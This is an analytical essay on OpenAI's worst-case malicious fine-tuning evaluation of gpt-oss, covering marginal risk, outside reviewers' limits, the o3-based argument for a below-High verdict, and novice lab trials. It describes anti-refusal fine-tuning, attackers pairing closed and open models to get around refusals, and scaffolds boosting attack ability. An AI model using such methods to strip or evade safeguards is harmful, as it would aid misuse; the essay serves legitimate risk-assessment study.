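If OpenAI had finished a little earlier, it would have had to defend releasing the same model with a larger lead over other open models. A verdict on marginal risk can reasonably depend on the date, because what a release adds depends on what people already have. But this also gives developers some control over the verdict. A company that finds its model too far ahead can wait for a rival to catch up, then release its own model unchanged and correctly report a small marginal risk.

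Delaying a release gives defenders more time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only 6 to 12 months. If those estimates are right, releasing an open model that is ahead of the others mostly makes a capability openly available some months earlier. The added harm is what people do with it in those months, plus any lasting effect on what other developers build. But if each release is judged against the open models already available, whichever developer releases first sets the standard, and that developer may have done no comparable testing.

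### Many small steps

Wallace and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to marginal reasoning, which is that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical without any one of them being a clear jump. For example, if the best open model scored 18% on TroubleshootingBench, about what R1 scored, and five developers in turn each released a model 4 points better than the last, the fifth model would score 38%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%.

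| Release | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the starting point | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 4 points | 4 points | No |
| 2 | 26% | 4 points | 8 points | No |
| 3 | 30% | 4 points | 12 points | No |
| 4 | 34% | 4 points | 16 points | No |
| 5 | 38% | 4 points | 20 points | Yes |

Each gain is about two questions out of 52. Every developer could truthfully say that its model scored within noise of the previous one, yet after five releases the score has more than doubled. The fine-tuned gpt-oss, at 25.7%, would be close to the second release in this series, so it made nearly two of these gains at once. Small test sets make the problem worse because gains are harder to measure on them and therefore easier to call insignificant.

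A release that adds little by itself can still help developers build the next model sooner and at lower cost. gpt-oss has a permissive licence and shows its reasoning in full, so other developers can build on it directly or train their own models on its output. A comparison with existing models doesn't measure this effect on later ones.

Wallace and colleagues proposed considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The fifth developer in a series would then have to stop, or at least examine its model much more closely, even if that model added no more risk than the first developer's. OpenAI assessed both kinds of risk for gpt-oss, so the release did not rest on marginal risk alone. But considering absolute risk protects against a gradual increase only if the threshold stays fixed and the tests are good enough to show when a model has reached it.

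It also works only if enough developers apply it. Once one of them has published the 38% model, a second developer with an equally good model can say that withholding it would protect hardly anyone. This is the strongest argument for the marginal standard. Publishing a model can also have benefits. Casper and colleagues noted that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. If the dangerous capability is already available, a developer that keeps its model private gives up such benefits and may improve safety very little.

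The argument is weaker when the second model is cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or more popular than the first. Casper and colleagues reported that gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. When copies spread that fast, developers who discover after the fifth release that the series has become too dangerous can't make everyone return to the fourth.

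## What the outside reviewers were shown, asked for and got

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to review its malicious fine-tuning. Kang co-wrote several of the papers that Wallace and colleagues cite on AI agents exploiting software vulnerabilities. All three advised OpenAI on how it trained and tested the model. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model, but OpenAI reported no such testing by METR or Kang.

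Someone who reviews a method can spot a badly designed experiment but relies on the developer to run it and report the results, while someone who tests the model produces independent evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes the same distinction and explains that the company mostly wanted a review because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. OpenAI thought outsiders would be more useful checking its claims than repeating the work.

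That is a good reason not to ask METR to redo the training, but it doesn't explain why METR could not have tested the finished model, which takes far less equipment. OpenAI reported no outside tests of the cybersecurity model, so every published score for it is the company's own.

SecureBio's part in the study was also less independent than its later work. Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI and SecureBio ran the four knowledge tests "together", and OpenAI published the results. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had a week with two pre-release versions, with biological content filtering switched off, and published its own findings. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of the method.

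### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the model's attempts at the tests. According to METR, the preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model fine-tuned in the same way, not from gpt-oss. The reviewers could then question the researchers in a one-hour session, according to OpenAI's model card. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' advice.

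The review came early enough to change the training, but this meant the reviewers could not see how gpt-oss itself failed. Wallace and colleagues later blamed many of its cybersecurity failures on poor time management and badly formatted tool requests. An outsider reading transcripts of those failures might have been able to judge whether better software around the model would have fixed them. METR checked OpenAI's follow-up against the published paper and did not mention seeing any gpt-oss transcripts.

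OpenAI also limited the scope of the reviewers' recommendations to those that would improve elicitation or add tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had included mitigations too, and METR made one low-priority suggestion about them.

Fourteen business days, just under three weeks, is probably too short for a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help, or for further pre-training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Both would have filled important gaps in the study. If the reviewers did not ask for them, that may only be because the rules excluded them.

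### What the reviewers could publish

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post about the review to OpenAI for approval. It published the post eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI, which considers its drafts confidential, had one passage removed that referred to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version. The passage was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI had responded to its request for clear criteria for High. METR disclosed the edit and said that its conclusions had not changed.

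Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in a way METR found relevant, but they don't know what the difference was. The cut text was short, but it concerned the one urgent request that METR considers only partly met.

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. It called them illustrative, so METR's terms may have been different. The excerpts require assessors to get written approval before they publish. They also make the contract terms confidential, along with the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI never released the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so an assessor bound by these terms would need permission to publish that model's outputs, even though anyone can download the original gpt-oss. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

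OpenAI says it checks assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking for hazardous details is sensible in biology, but the same right of approval covers criticism of OpenAI's own procedures, and readers can't tell from a published post what an assessor chose to leave out. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. It did not say which of the gpt-oss reviewers it paid.

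### METR's six urgent requests

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. METR made these because o3, which it described as close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. An error in that test could therefore have affected whether a model counted as High.

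| METR's request | What OpenAI did | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Run more checks on the ProtocolQA results | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and reran all models | Implemented |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols in which o3 had planted errors | Implemented |
| Plot how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computing at test time | Published plots for one biology test and for the capture-the-flag challenges | Implemented |
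| Clarify the computing power, expertise and data that low-resource attackers are assumed to have | Described a single attacker with a seven-figure budget | Implemented |
| Report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and separate refusals from lack of ability | Added results for a version with only anti-refusal training | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Gave a reason for using ProtocolQA but published no clear criteria | Partly addressed |

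METR did not say what was wrong with the earlier version of ProtocolQA or how much it had inflated the scores. Correcting it presumably moved the models' scores further below the experts', which made a finding of High less likely. OpenAI was right to make the correction, and rerunning every model kept the comparisons fair. But the correction favoured the company, and outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI published only the new figures.

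METR classed the request for added protocol data as elicitation, but OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had tested such data "to confirm no harmful uplift". A team that expects to find no uplift may stop sooner than one that is trying to produce it. There is no evidence that OpenAI stopped early, but it published too little about the size of the data set for readers to rule it out.

METR credited OpenAI only with the plot of voting on a biology test, but Wallace and colleagues also published two plots for cybersecurity, one for repeated attempts and one for letting the model choose among its own proposed commands.

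OpenAI responded less fully to the recommendation about low-resource attackers. METR counted it as implemented because the paper defines a threat model, but the definition doesn't describe what an attacker with less money could do.

Wallace and colleagues described refusals mostly in words and gave no table of refusal rates by test. But the anti-refusal version's scores largely settle METR's question, because they measure what the model could do once it complied.

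OpenAI listed the request for clear criteria among the recommendations it had implemented. METR disagreed and raised the matter again after the release, because OpenAI had not published the thresholds it used.

OpenAI also made changes that matched none of METR's six requests. It described its human experts more fully, ran the latest version of SecureBio's virology test, tried a stronger scaffold in cybersecurity, and checked with its own researchers that it was using the best training settings. The model card does not identify who asked for each change.

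### Three urgent requests OpenAI turned down

In the model card, OpenAI described three high-urgency recommendations that it did not adopt. None of these recommendations is among METR's six, and OpenAI did not name the reviewers who made them.

One suggestion from the reviewers was to use best-of-N scaffolding on all the evaluations, with a judge (the same model or another one) picking the best of several answers. OpenAI expected limited gains beyond the experiments it had already done.

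This is the weakest of the paper's three replies. The paper's experiments covered voting on one multiple-choice biology test and a similar selection method in cybersecurity, and neither shows what would happen on ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench. Unlike a vote, a good judge can find a correct answer that the model gives only occasionally.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7% on TroubleshootingBench, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%. As a rough estimate, suppose the model answers each question four times, with an independent 25.7% chance of being right each time. At least one answer would then be right on about 70% of the questions (1 − 0.743⁴), and the judge would have to pick a right answer on about 52% of those to reach the threshold.

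Those assumptions are generous, because the model probably can't answer some questions however often it tries. If it can never answer half of them and is right 51.4% of the time on the rest, its average is still 25.7%. Four attempts would then include a right answer on only 47% of all questions, and the judge would have to pick it out 77% of the time when there was one. gpt-oss may be a poor judge of its own work, since it gained little from choosing among its own proposals in cybersecurity. A stronger model might judge better. OpenAI could probably have checked this with little effort, since the two tests have only 52 and 108 questions.

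OpenAI later set a stricter standard in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends that anyone estimating what a model can do use the strongest credible setup, and treats avoidable under-elicitation as "a measurement failure". It cites a cyber range test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%. The playbook appeared almost ten months after gpt-oss and is mainly about models that act over many steps, so it isn't a fair standard for everything OpenAI did in 2025. But under that standard, expecting a small gain would not justify skipping the measurement.

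Reviewers also asked OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a unique safety signal, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

Before TroubleshootingBench existed, ProtocolQA was the only biology test on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so keeping it made it easier to argue that a model was below High. By the time of the release, OpenAI also had TroubleshootingBench, on which both o3 and gpt-oss fell short of the experts. Dropping ProtocolQA would therefore have left a smaller gap than OpenAI suggested and probably would not have changed the result. Keeping both tests was still reasonable, since they use different protocols and support the same conclusion.

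The remaining request concerned attackers who could use a strong closed model for every question it will answer and turn to an open model only when the closed one refuses. The reviewers seem to have wanted OpenAI to score this combination by counting the closed model's refusals as zero, then substituting the open model's answers. If the closed model refuses a share r of the questions and the open model scores s on those, the open model adds r × s to the combined score. With 40% refused and a score of 60%, it adds 24 percentage points.

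OpenAI replied that closed models had not refused its harmless proxy tests, except for the Gryphon questions, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks. This is correct for the tests they didn't refuse, where r is zero and the open model adds nothing. OpenAI could still have done the calculation for the Gryphon questions, though it would probably not have made gpt-oss look unusually dangerous, since rival open models had similar or higher scores there and could fill the same gaps. However, the reply does expose a weakness in the tests, because harmless questions can measure skill but not how much an attacker gains from a model that will answer when others refuse.

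### Counts that do not agree

OpenAI and METR both published figures on how many recommendations OpenAI followed. OpenAI's figures cover the recommendations of all three reviewers, while METR's cover only its own.

| | All recommendations | Adopted | High-urgency | High-urgency adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for all reviewers | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| METR, for its own | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5, and 1 partly |

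The 8 is the sum of the categories in METR's table: 5 of 7 recommendations on elicitation, 2 of 6 on additional evaluations, 0 of 1 on mitigations and 1 of 3 on other information. But METR also wrote that OpenAI had indicated in the model card that it incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. Neither the original model card, issued on 5 August, nor the later version gives a separate figure for METR.

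The high-urgency totals don't agree either. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other five. Even if all five were high-urgency, adding METR's six would give 11, but OpenAI reported 12. OpenAI's figures also imply that it acted on two less urgent recommendations in total, while METR's table implies three from METR alone. Neither organisation has explained the differences.

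In another mismatch, the model card's appendix describes ten implemented recommendations instead of 11. By its own count, OpenAI did not act on 11 others, but the appendix gives reasons for rejecting only the three urgent ones. The remaining eight have no public explanation, although METR wrote that OpenAI had told the reviewers its reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt.

These discrepancies are small and don't change any test score, but they make it unwise to cite "9 of 12" as a measure of how well OpenAI responded. A count also gives a clearer sentence in the paper the same weight as a new benchmark with its own panel of experts. By METR's count, OpenAI followed most of its advice on drawing out the model's abilities but only a third of its advice on additional tests.

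### What the review can vouch for

The review improved the study. OpenAI added training data for the model's weakest skill and built a protocol test whose answers are not online. The new test was especially useful because the verdict on biology no longer had to depend on a single test made from published protocols. The extra work suggests that OpenAI wanted more than an endorsement.

In the model card, OpenAI wrote that it had engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its method. METR's account describes something closer to review than validation. METR did not rerun any of the training, assess the model's overall capabilities or evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. It asked OpenAI to make the reasons for its thresholds clear, but OpenAI had not asked METR to judge whether those reasons were valid.

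METR's recommendations went to the researchers and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, so the people who judged the risk level could take the criticism into account. The reviewers had no part in that judgement, and it isn't reasonable to cite METR in support of the claim that gpt-oss was below High or safe to release. One can reasonably cite METR in support of the claim that OpenAI looked seriously for dangerous capabilities, provided one adds that OpenAI didn't use most of METR's further test suggestions.

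### Peer review at ICLR

The paper later went through peer review for the 2026 ICLR conference. ICLR scheduled the reviews for 10 October to 1 November 2025, more than two months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, so they could not have affected the release decision.

On 27 November, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website that handles its reviews, had exposed the identities of authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempts at collusion followed, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. ICLR froze the discussion and reset every paper's scores to what they had been before the authors replied, so the scores could not reflect whether a reply had satisfied a reviewer.

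ICLR accepted the paper by Wallace and colleagues. The conference page and proceedings record include the abstract but not the reviewers' objections or the authors' replies, so they don't show what the reviewers questioned or whether an objection prompted the abstract's new ending, about limited net new harm. Acceptance shows that the conference considered the work worth publishing, but it is not a second check of the unpublished data or of OpenAI's verdict.

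## How OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High capability

OpenAI has not published a full explanation of why its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) placed the fine-tuned gpt-oss below High. Wallace and colleagues described the determination only as "a holistic process" that also considers threat models, available safeguards and other factors. OpenAI came closest to giving reasons in the model card's discussion of biology, where it wrote that the model did not yet meet the High indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging and noted that it could not process images.

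Both documents nevertheless contain an argument for the verdict, which depends on o3:

1. The SAG had judged o3 to be below High.
2. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss scores at or below o3's level overall.
3. The tests measure the abilities that would make a model High.
4. Therefore, the fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High.

With this argument, nobody has to say exactly where High begins. If o3 is below the line and gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, then gpt-oss is below it too. But any mistake about o3 carries over to gpt-oss. OpenAI also used largely the same biology tests to judge o3 and to compare gpt-oss with it. If those tests miss an important ability, OpenAI could have overlooked it in both models.

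The argument holds up well for cybersecurity, because o3 was far below High there, but the conclusion about biology is much less secure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) puts ChatGPT agent, a newer model, at about o3's level in cybersecurity and also below High. Even if better training had taken gpt-oss a few points past o3 on the capture-the-flag challenges, it would still have been far from automating attacks on well-defended targets.

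### How close o3 was to High

o3 and o4-mini were the first models OpenAI launched under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI reported that the SAG had determined that neither reached High in any category. By July 2025, however, the company was describing its earlier models as "already on the cusp of High capability classification" in biology. It wrote this in the system card for ChatGPT agent without naming the models, but the card uses o3 as its main point of comparison. That fits METR's description of o3 as close to the threshold.

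Because o3 was just below High, a small error in rating o3 or in comparing gpt-oss with it could change the conclusion that gpt-oss was below High. The comparison was also mixed. The fine-tuned gpt-oss trailed o3 on both tests of protocol troubleshooting but led it by nearly five points on SecureBio's test about pathogens.

The argument may hold despite gpt-oss's lead on pathogens. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to get every step right, so help with the hardest step may matter more than average help across all the steps. If the hardest step is working out why an experiment failed, gpt-oss was weaker than o3 at the step that may matter most. This is probably the best reason for accepting the comparison, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on the troubleshooting tests.

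### ProtocolQA and the choice of baseline

METR found that o3 beat the experts on three of four biology tests, but that count depends on which expert baseline is used. The four tests were presumably the long-form questions on biological threats, virology troubleshooting, Tacit Knowledge and ProtocolQA, the only one on which o3 fell short. On Tacit Knowledge, o3 scored above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but below the experts' consensus (80%). Measured against the consensus, o3 was ahead on only two of the four tests.

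ProtocolQA could move the count in the other direction. When OpenAI launched o3, it published a ProtocolQA score of 43%, one point above the median expert, for a version that could browse and did not refuse requests. OpenAI later lowered the score, citing further "decontamination", which means removing ways for the model to get answers without working them out. With the original score and the median baseline, o3 was ahead of the experts on all four tests. OpenAI had still judged o3 to be below High, so beating the median expert on ProtocolQA was evidently not enough for a High rating.

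In the model card, OpenAI wrote that it had kept ProtocolQA as "a required component of the assessment". This could mean that OpenAI always runs the test, or that a model must pass it to count as High. If a model must pass it, 108 questions about common laboratory protocols could keep a model below High however well it did on everything else. When the SAG judged o3, it did not yet have TroubleshootingBench as a second test of this skill.

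The table compares o3, the fine-tuned gpt-oss and ChatGPT agent with the human baselines OpenAI published. For all three models, it uses versions that can browse and do not refuse requests.

| Test and human baseline | o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions, about 20% | Above | Above | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting, average of 40% | Above | Above | Above |
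| Tacit Knowledge, 80th percentile of 63% | Above | Above | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge, consensus of 80% | Below | Below | Below |
| ProtocolQA, median of 42% | Below (above in the first published score) | Below | Below |
| ProtocolQA, higher baseline of 54% | Below | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, 80th percentile of 36.4% | Below | Below | Not published |
| **OpenAI's decision in biology** | **Below High** | **Below High** | **Treated as High** |

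With the corrected scores, the three models passed and failed the same baselines wherever OpenAI published results for all of them, yet OpenAI treated only one as High. The baselines alone therefore cannot explain the decisions. OpenAI may have given weight to the size of the gaps, the impressions of experts who used the models, or ChatGPT agent's skill at combining information from many sources.

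### The precaution OpenAI took with ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, 19 days before it released gpt-oss. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High capability in biology. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it was acting as a precaution because recent gains that looked minor individually could together take a model across the High threshold.

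SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on tasks that gained a lot from searching and analysing several sources, and about as well on other tasks. On ten very difficult biology questions that mainly required a thorough literature search, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so these scores exaggerate the overall difference between the models.

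OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. The experts thought it could help users significantly, particularly graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They expected that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, since the model gave some wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI therefore treated the model as High, despite serious doubts about how much it could help a beginner.

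OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after releasing gpt-oss. It treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification of ChatGPT agent a best practice for other developers.

There is a good case for applying the same caution to gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version was close to o3, which was close to High, and the warning about small gains adding up also applies to open models. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards after making decisions, but OpenAI can't recall released weights if its assessment changes.

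OpenAI did have a reason to set the High threshold between o3 and ChatGPT agent. The agent improved on o3 in ways that outside testers thought would be useful to an attacker, while gpt-oss did worse than o3 at troubleshooting even after fine-tuning. If being near the threshold were enough for a High classification, developers would have to treat o3 and many similar models as High, which would in effect lower the threshold. A High classification would also have had much more serious consequences for gpt-oss, because OpenAI could still launch ChatGPT agent with safeguards but would probably have had to withhold gpt-oss.

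The disagreement depends on three quantities: p, the probability that a model is really High when the evidence is inconclusive; L, the expected harm from wrongly treating it as below High; and C, the harm from caution. Caution is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/L. Releasing the weights raises both L and C. If it makes L 100 times as large and C 20 times as large, OpenAI should be cautious at one-fifth of the probability that would justify caution for a hosted model. If C rises by a larger factor than L, OpenAI should require stronger evidence before holding the model back.

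OpenAI published no estimate of any of these quantities. It also did not explain why it treated ChatGPT agent as High in July as a precaution but did not do the same for gpt-oss, when it had no proof that either ChatGPT agent or the fine-tuned gpt-oss model reached High. The same caution could reasonably have led to a different conclusion in biology, particularly because the release was irreversible. It would not have changed the conclusion in cybersecurity, where the models were much further below the High threshold.

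After the release, some commentators welcomed the fine-tuning and the outside review but thought the tests could not rule out High capability for either o3 or gpt-oss. Others considered gpt-oss less dangerous than its scores suggested, because it often made up facts and did poorly on less familiar tests.

### The thresholds OpenAI did not share

After the release, METR again asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

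Pre-registration means recording a criterion before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to get the answer they want. An internal record can help a company avoid fooling itself, but outsiders have to trust that the record exists and that the company followed it. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench during the gpt-oss assessment and published the test's threshold of 36.4%, but did not say whether it had set that number before testing the models.

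If OpenAI published the criteria, readers could check whether it had applied the same standard to o3, gpt-oss and ChatGPT agent. They could also see whether a model has to beat the median expert, the 80th-percentile expert or the consensus, and on how many tests. Publishing the numbers would probably not be hazardous, because OpenAI had already published the human baselines, and knowing that a model must score 54% on a test does not help anyone make a pathogen.

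The better arguments for keeping some flexibility concern how people use thresholds. A developer that commits publicly to a pass mark may release a model that scores one point below it without considering other evidence. Tests also become outdated, and new ones may reveal problems that the old ones missed. If OpenAI had strictly required a model to beat the experts on ProtocolQA before rating it High, it would have placed ChatGPT agent below High. Using judgement made OpenAI more cautious in that case, but it could make the company less cautious when it wants to release a model.

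METR recognised that fixed public thresholds are hard to maintain when developers add new tests. It suggested that a developer could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the evaluations. OpenAI had already given METR unpublished material under a nondisclosure agreement, so it could probably have shared its thresholds the same way.

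Clear criteria would also show what part safeguards play in the determination. If safeguards normally influence it, an open model should need a wider safety margin than a hosted one, because an attacker can remove most of the open model's safeguards. OpenAI did not say whether the SAG had required a wider margin for gpt-oss.

### Do test scores predict help in a laboratory?

The argument from o3 also assumes that scores on written tests track how much a model would help a novice. A much more direct experiment was under way when OpenAI released gpt-oss. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work alone on five tasks that modelled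 parts of producing a virus.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI (including o3), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. GPT-5 became available partway through the study. The other 76 participants could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. This control group resembles the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition of High. Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols or technical instruction.

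The main outcome was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling.

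Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. The researchers combined data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered main outcome.

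The trial is reassuring about o3, because novices could use it along with several comparable or better models and the gain was modest at most. Strong scores on biology tests evidently do not guarantee that beginners will succeed in the lab. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more useful than o3, it probably would not have helped these participants much more. But OpenAI could not have relied on this result in August 2025, because the trial was still running.

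The trial offers less support for using particular test scores to decide what a model can help with. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge that people usually learn from a mentor. It was much easier than expected, and AI help showed most clearly there. In DNA assembly, by contrast, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A low score on written troubleshooting may therefore be a poor guide to which practical steps would stop a beginner, and OpenAI gave such scores a lot of weight in its verdict.

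The participants were also very different from the attacker OpenAI had imagined. They had four hours of training in using AI and eight weeks in the laboratory, and they used general-purpose models rather than one that an expert had trained for biological harm. The trial measured an average effect, whereas a worst-case assessment has to consider unusually skilled or persistent people. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", citing the paper by Wallace and colleagues. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some tasks, so its success rates could be higher than they would be in a real attempt.

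Even if it were certain that AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, that would not settle whether a model is High. OpenAI's definition requires "meaningful" help, but the company has not said whether a 1.4-fold increase would count, or whether it would need to be twofold or tenfold. Hong and colleagues noted that researchers have no agreed standard for this. Without clear criteria, laboratory trials and test scores are both hard to interpret.

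### The new ending of the abstract

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues ended their abstract by linking the results to OpenAI's "decision to release the model". In the ICLR version, they instead said they believed that the net new harm "is limited".

The original sentence describes a company decision but not how much the results contributed to it. The new one is a judgement about harm, which goes further than a comparison of test scores. It also concerns marginal risk, so it does not by itself support the verdict that gpt-oss was below High capability, because that verdict concerns absolute risk.

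The researchers may have made the change to stay anonymous, rather than because they had become less confident about the release. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, and the phrase "our decision to release the model" would have revealed that the researchers worked at OpenAI. The first sentence changed in a similar way, from the risks of "releasing gpt-oss" to the risks of "the OpenAI gpt-oss model". The 2025 paper had already described the marginal risk as small. Both abstracts state that o3 is below High without giving the criteria for that judgement.

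## Whether the study found the model's real maximum, and for how long

OpenAI's finding that its fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below o3 would offer little reassurance if another team could train a much more capable version. Experiments can't directly establish the "worst case" in the title of Wallace and colleagues' paper. They show what the best attack so far achieved, and a better one may exist. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about its own attempts to retrain open models, describing the results as only a lower bound.

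Wallace and colleagues accepted that they might have fallen short of the model's maximum, mainly because their training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and they did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. But the study may also overstate what most attackers could achieve, since hardly any of them have OpenAI's staff, data and training system.

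### Small training sets

Reinforcement learning strengthens the skills that its tasks reward, so a skill that no task uses is unlikely to improve much. A larger and more varied set of tasks could therefore raise the model's maximum performance, especially in cybersecurity, where it trained on only 264 puzzles.

The specialist data added little to the biology results. This is weak evidence that the model was not simply short of data, because if it had been, the data it did get would probably have helped more. But OpenAI would have seen the same results if it had collected the wrong kind of data, and a real attacker might collect better data.

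A learning curve would help separate these explanations. The researchers could have trained separate copies of the model on a quarter, half and all of the data, then checked whether the scores were still rising. They published no such curve, and its slope greatly affects how much data an attacker would need. On TroubleshootingBench, the specialist data raised the score from 24.6% to 25.7%, still 10.7 points short of OpenAI's threshold. If each doubling of the data added another 1.1 points, an attacker would need nearly ten doublings, or about 850 times as much data, to reach the threshold. If each doubling added 3 points, the attacker would need 12 times as much.

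Outsiders can't turn those multiples into a budget, because OpenAI did not publish the size of its data set. WMDP, a public test of knowledge with potential for misuse, gives a rough idea of the cost. O'Brien and colleagues reported that its makers spent more than $200,000 on the questions and accompanying documents, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. They suspected that good data would be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power, but noted that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data affects how dangerous the resulting model is.

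The training recipe matters as well as the data. Casper and colleagues noted that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps, algorithm and examples, and that testing every combination would cost too much. They also listed ways of modifying a model that OpenAI did not report trying, such as merging it with another model or changing its internal activations as it runs. They treated how to choose modifications for a worst-case estimate as an open problem.

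### Simple software around the model

OpenAI gave the model little more than a browser or a terminal. Wallace and colleagues cited earlier research in which more elaborate scaffolds improved results by helping an AI agent track its progress and delegate parts of a task to sub-agents. They thought specialised security software or a combination of several language models might also help.

In cybersecurity, this is probably the most important of the three shortfalls, because gpt-oss failed there mostly through weak general skills as an agent. Ordinary software can stop a slow command, repair a malformed request and keep a list of leads the model has not followed up, though it can't supply an insight the model lacks.

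None of the extra methods OpenAI tried in cybersecurity added more than four points, which is evidence against a large gain. But those methods were further training and more sampling, and neither would have done much to stop the model from forgetting a lead. The cyber ranges leave more room for doubt in both directions. Every model scored zero there without help, so nobody knows how large a gap a better scaffold would have had to close.

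Minor testing choices can affect scores. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that this Chinese open model scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a short prompt from its developer that told it how to lay out its answers. The prompt may only have made the answers easier to grade, but an evaluator who left it out would have underestimated the model.

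A better scaffold is the easiest improvement for an attacker to make, because it requires no training run and one person can write it for everyone else. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can add a scaffold published years later.

### The biology texts that OpenAI filtered out

Wallace and colleagues argued that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge about the world, not from reasoning. Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts, because it can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Further pre-training on the missing documents might therefore teach the model facts that OpenAI's method could not.

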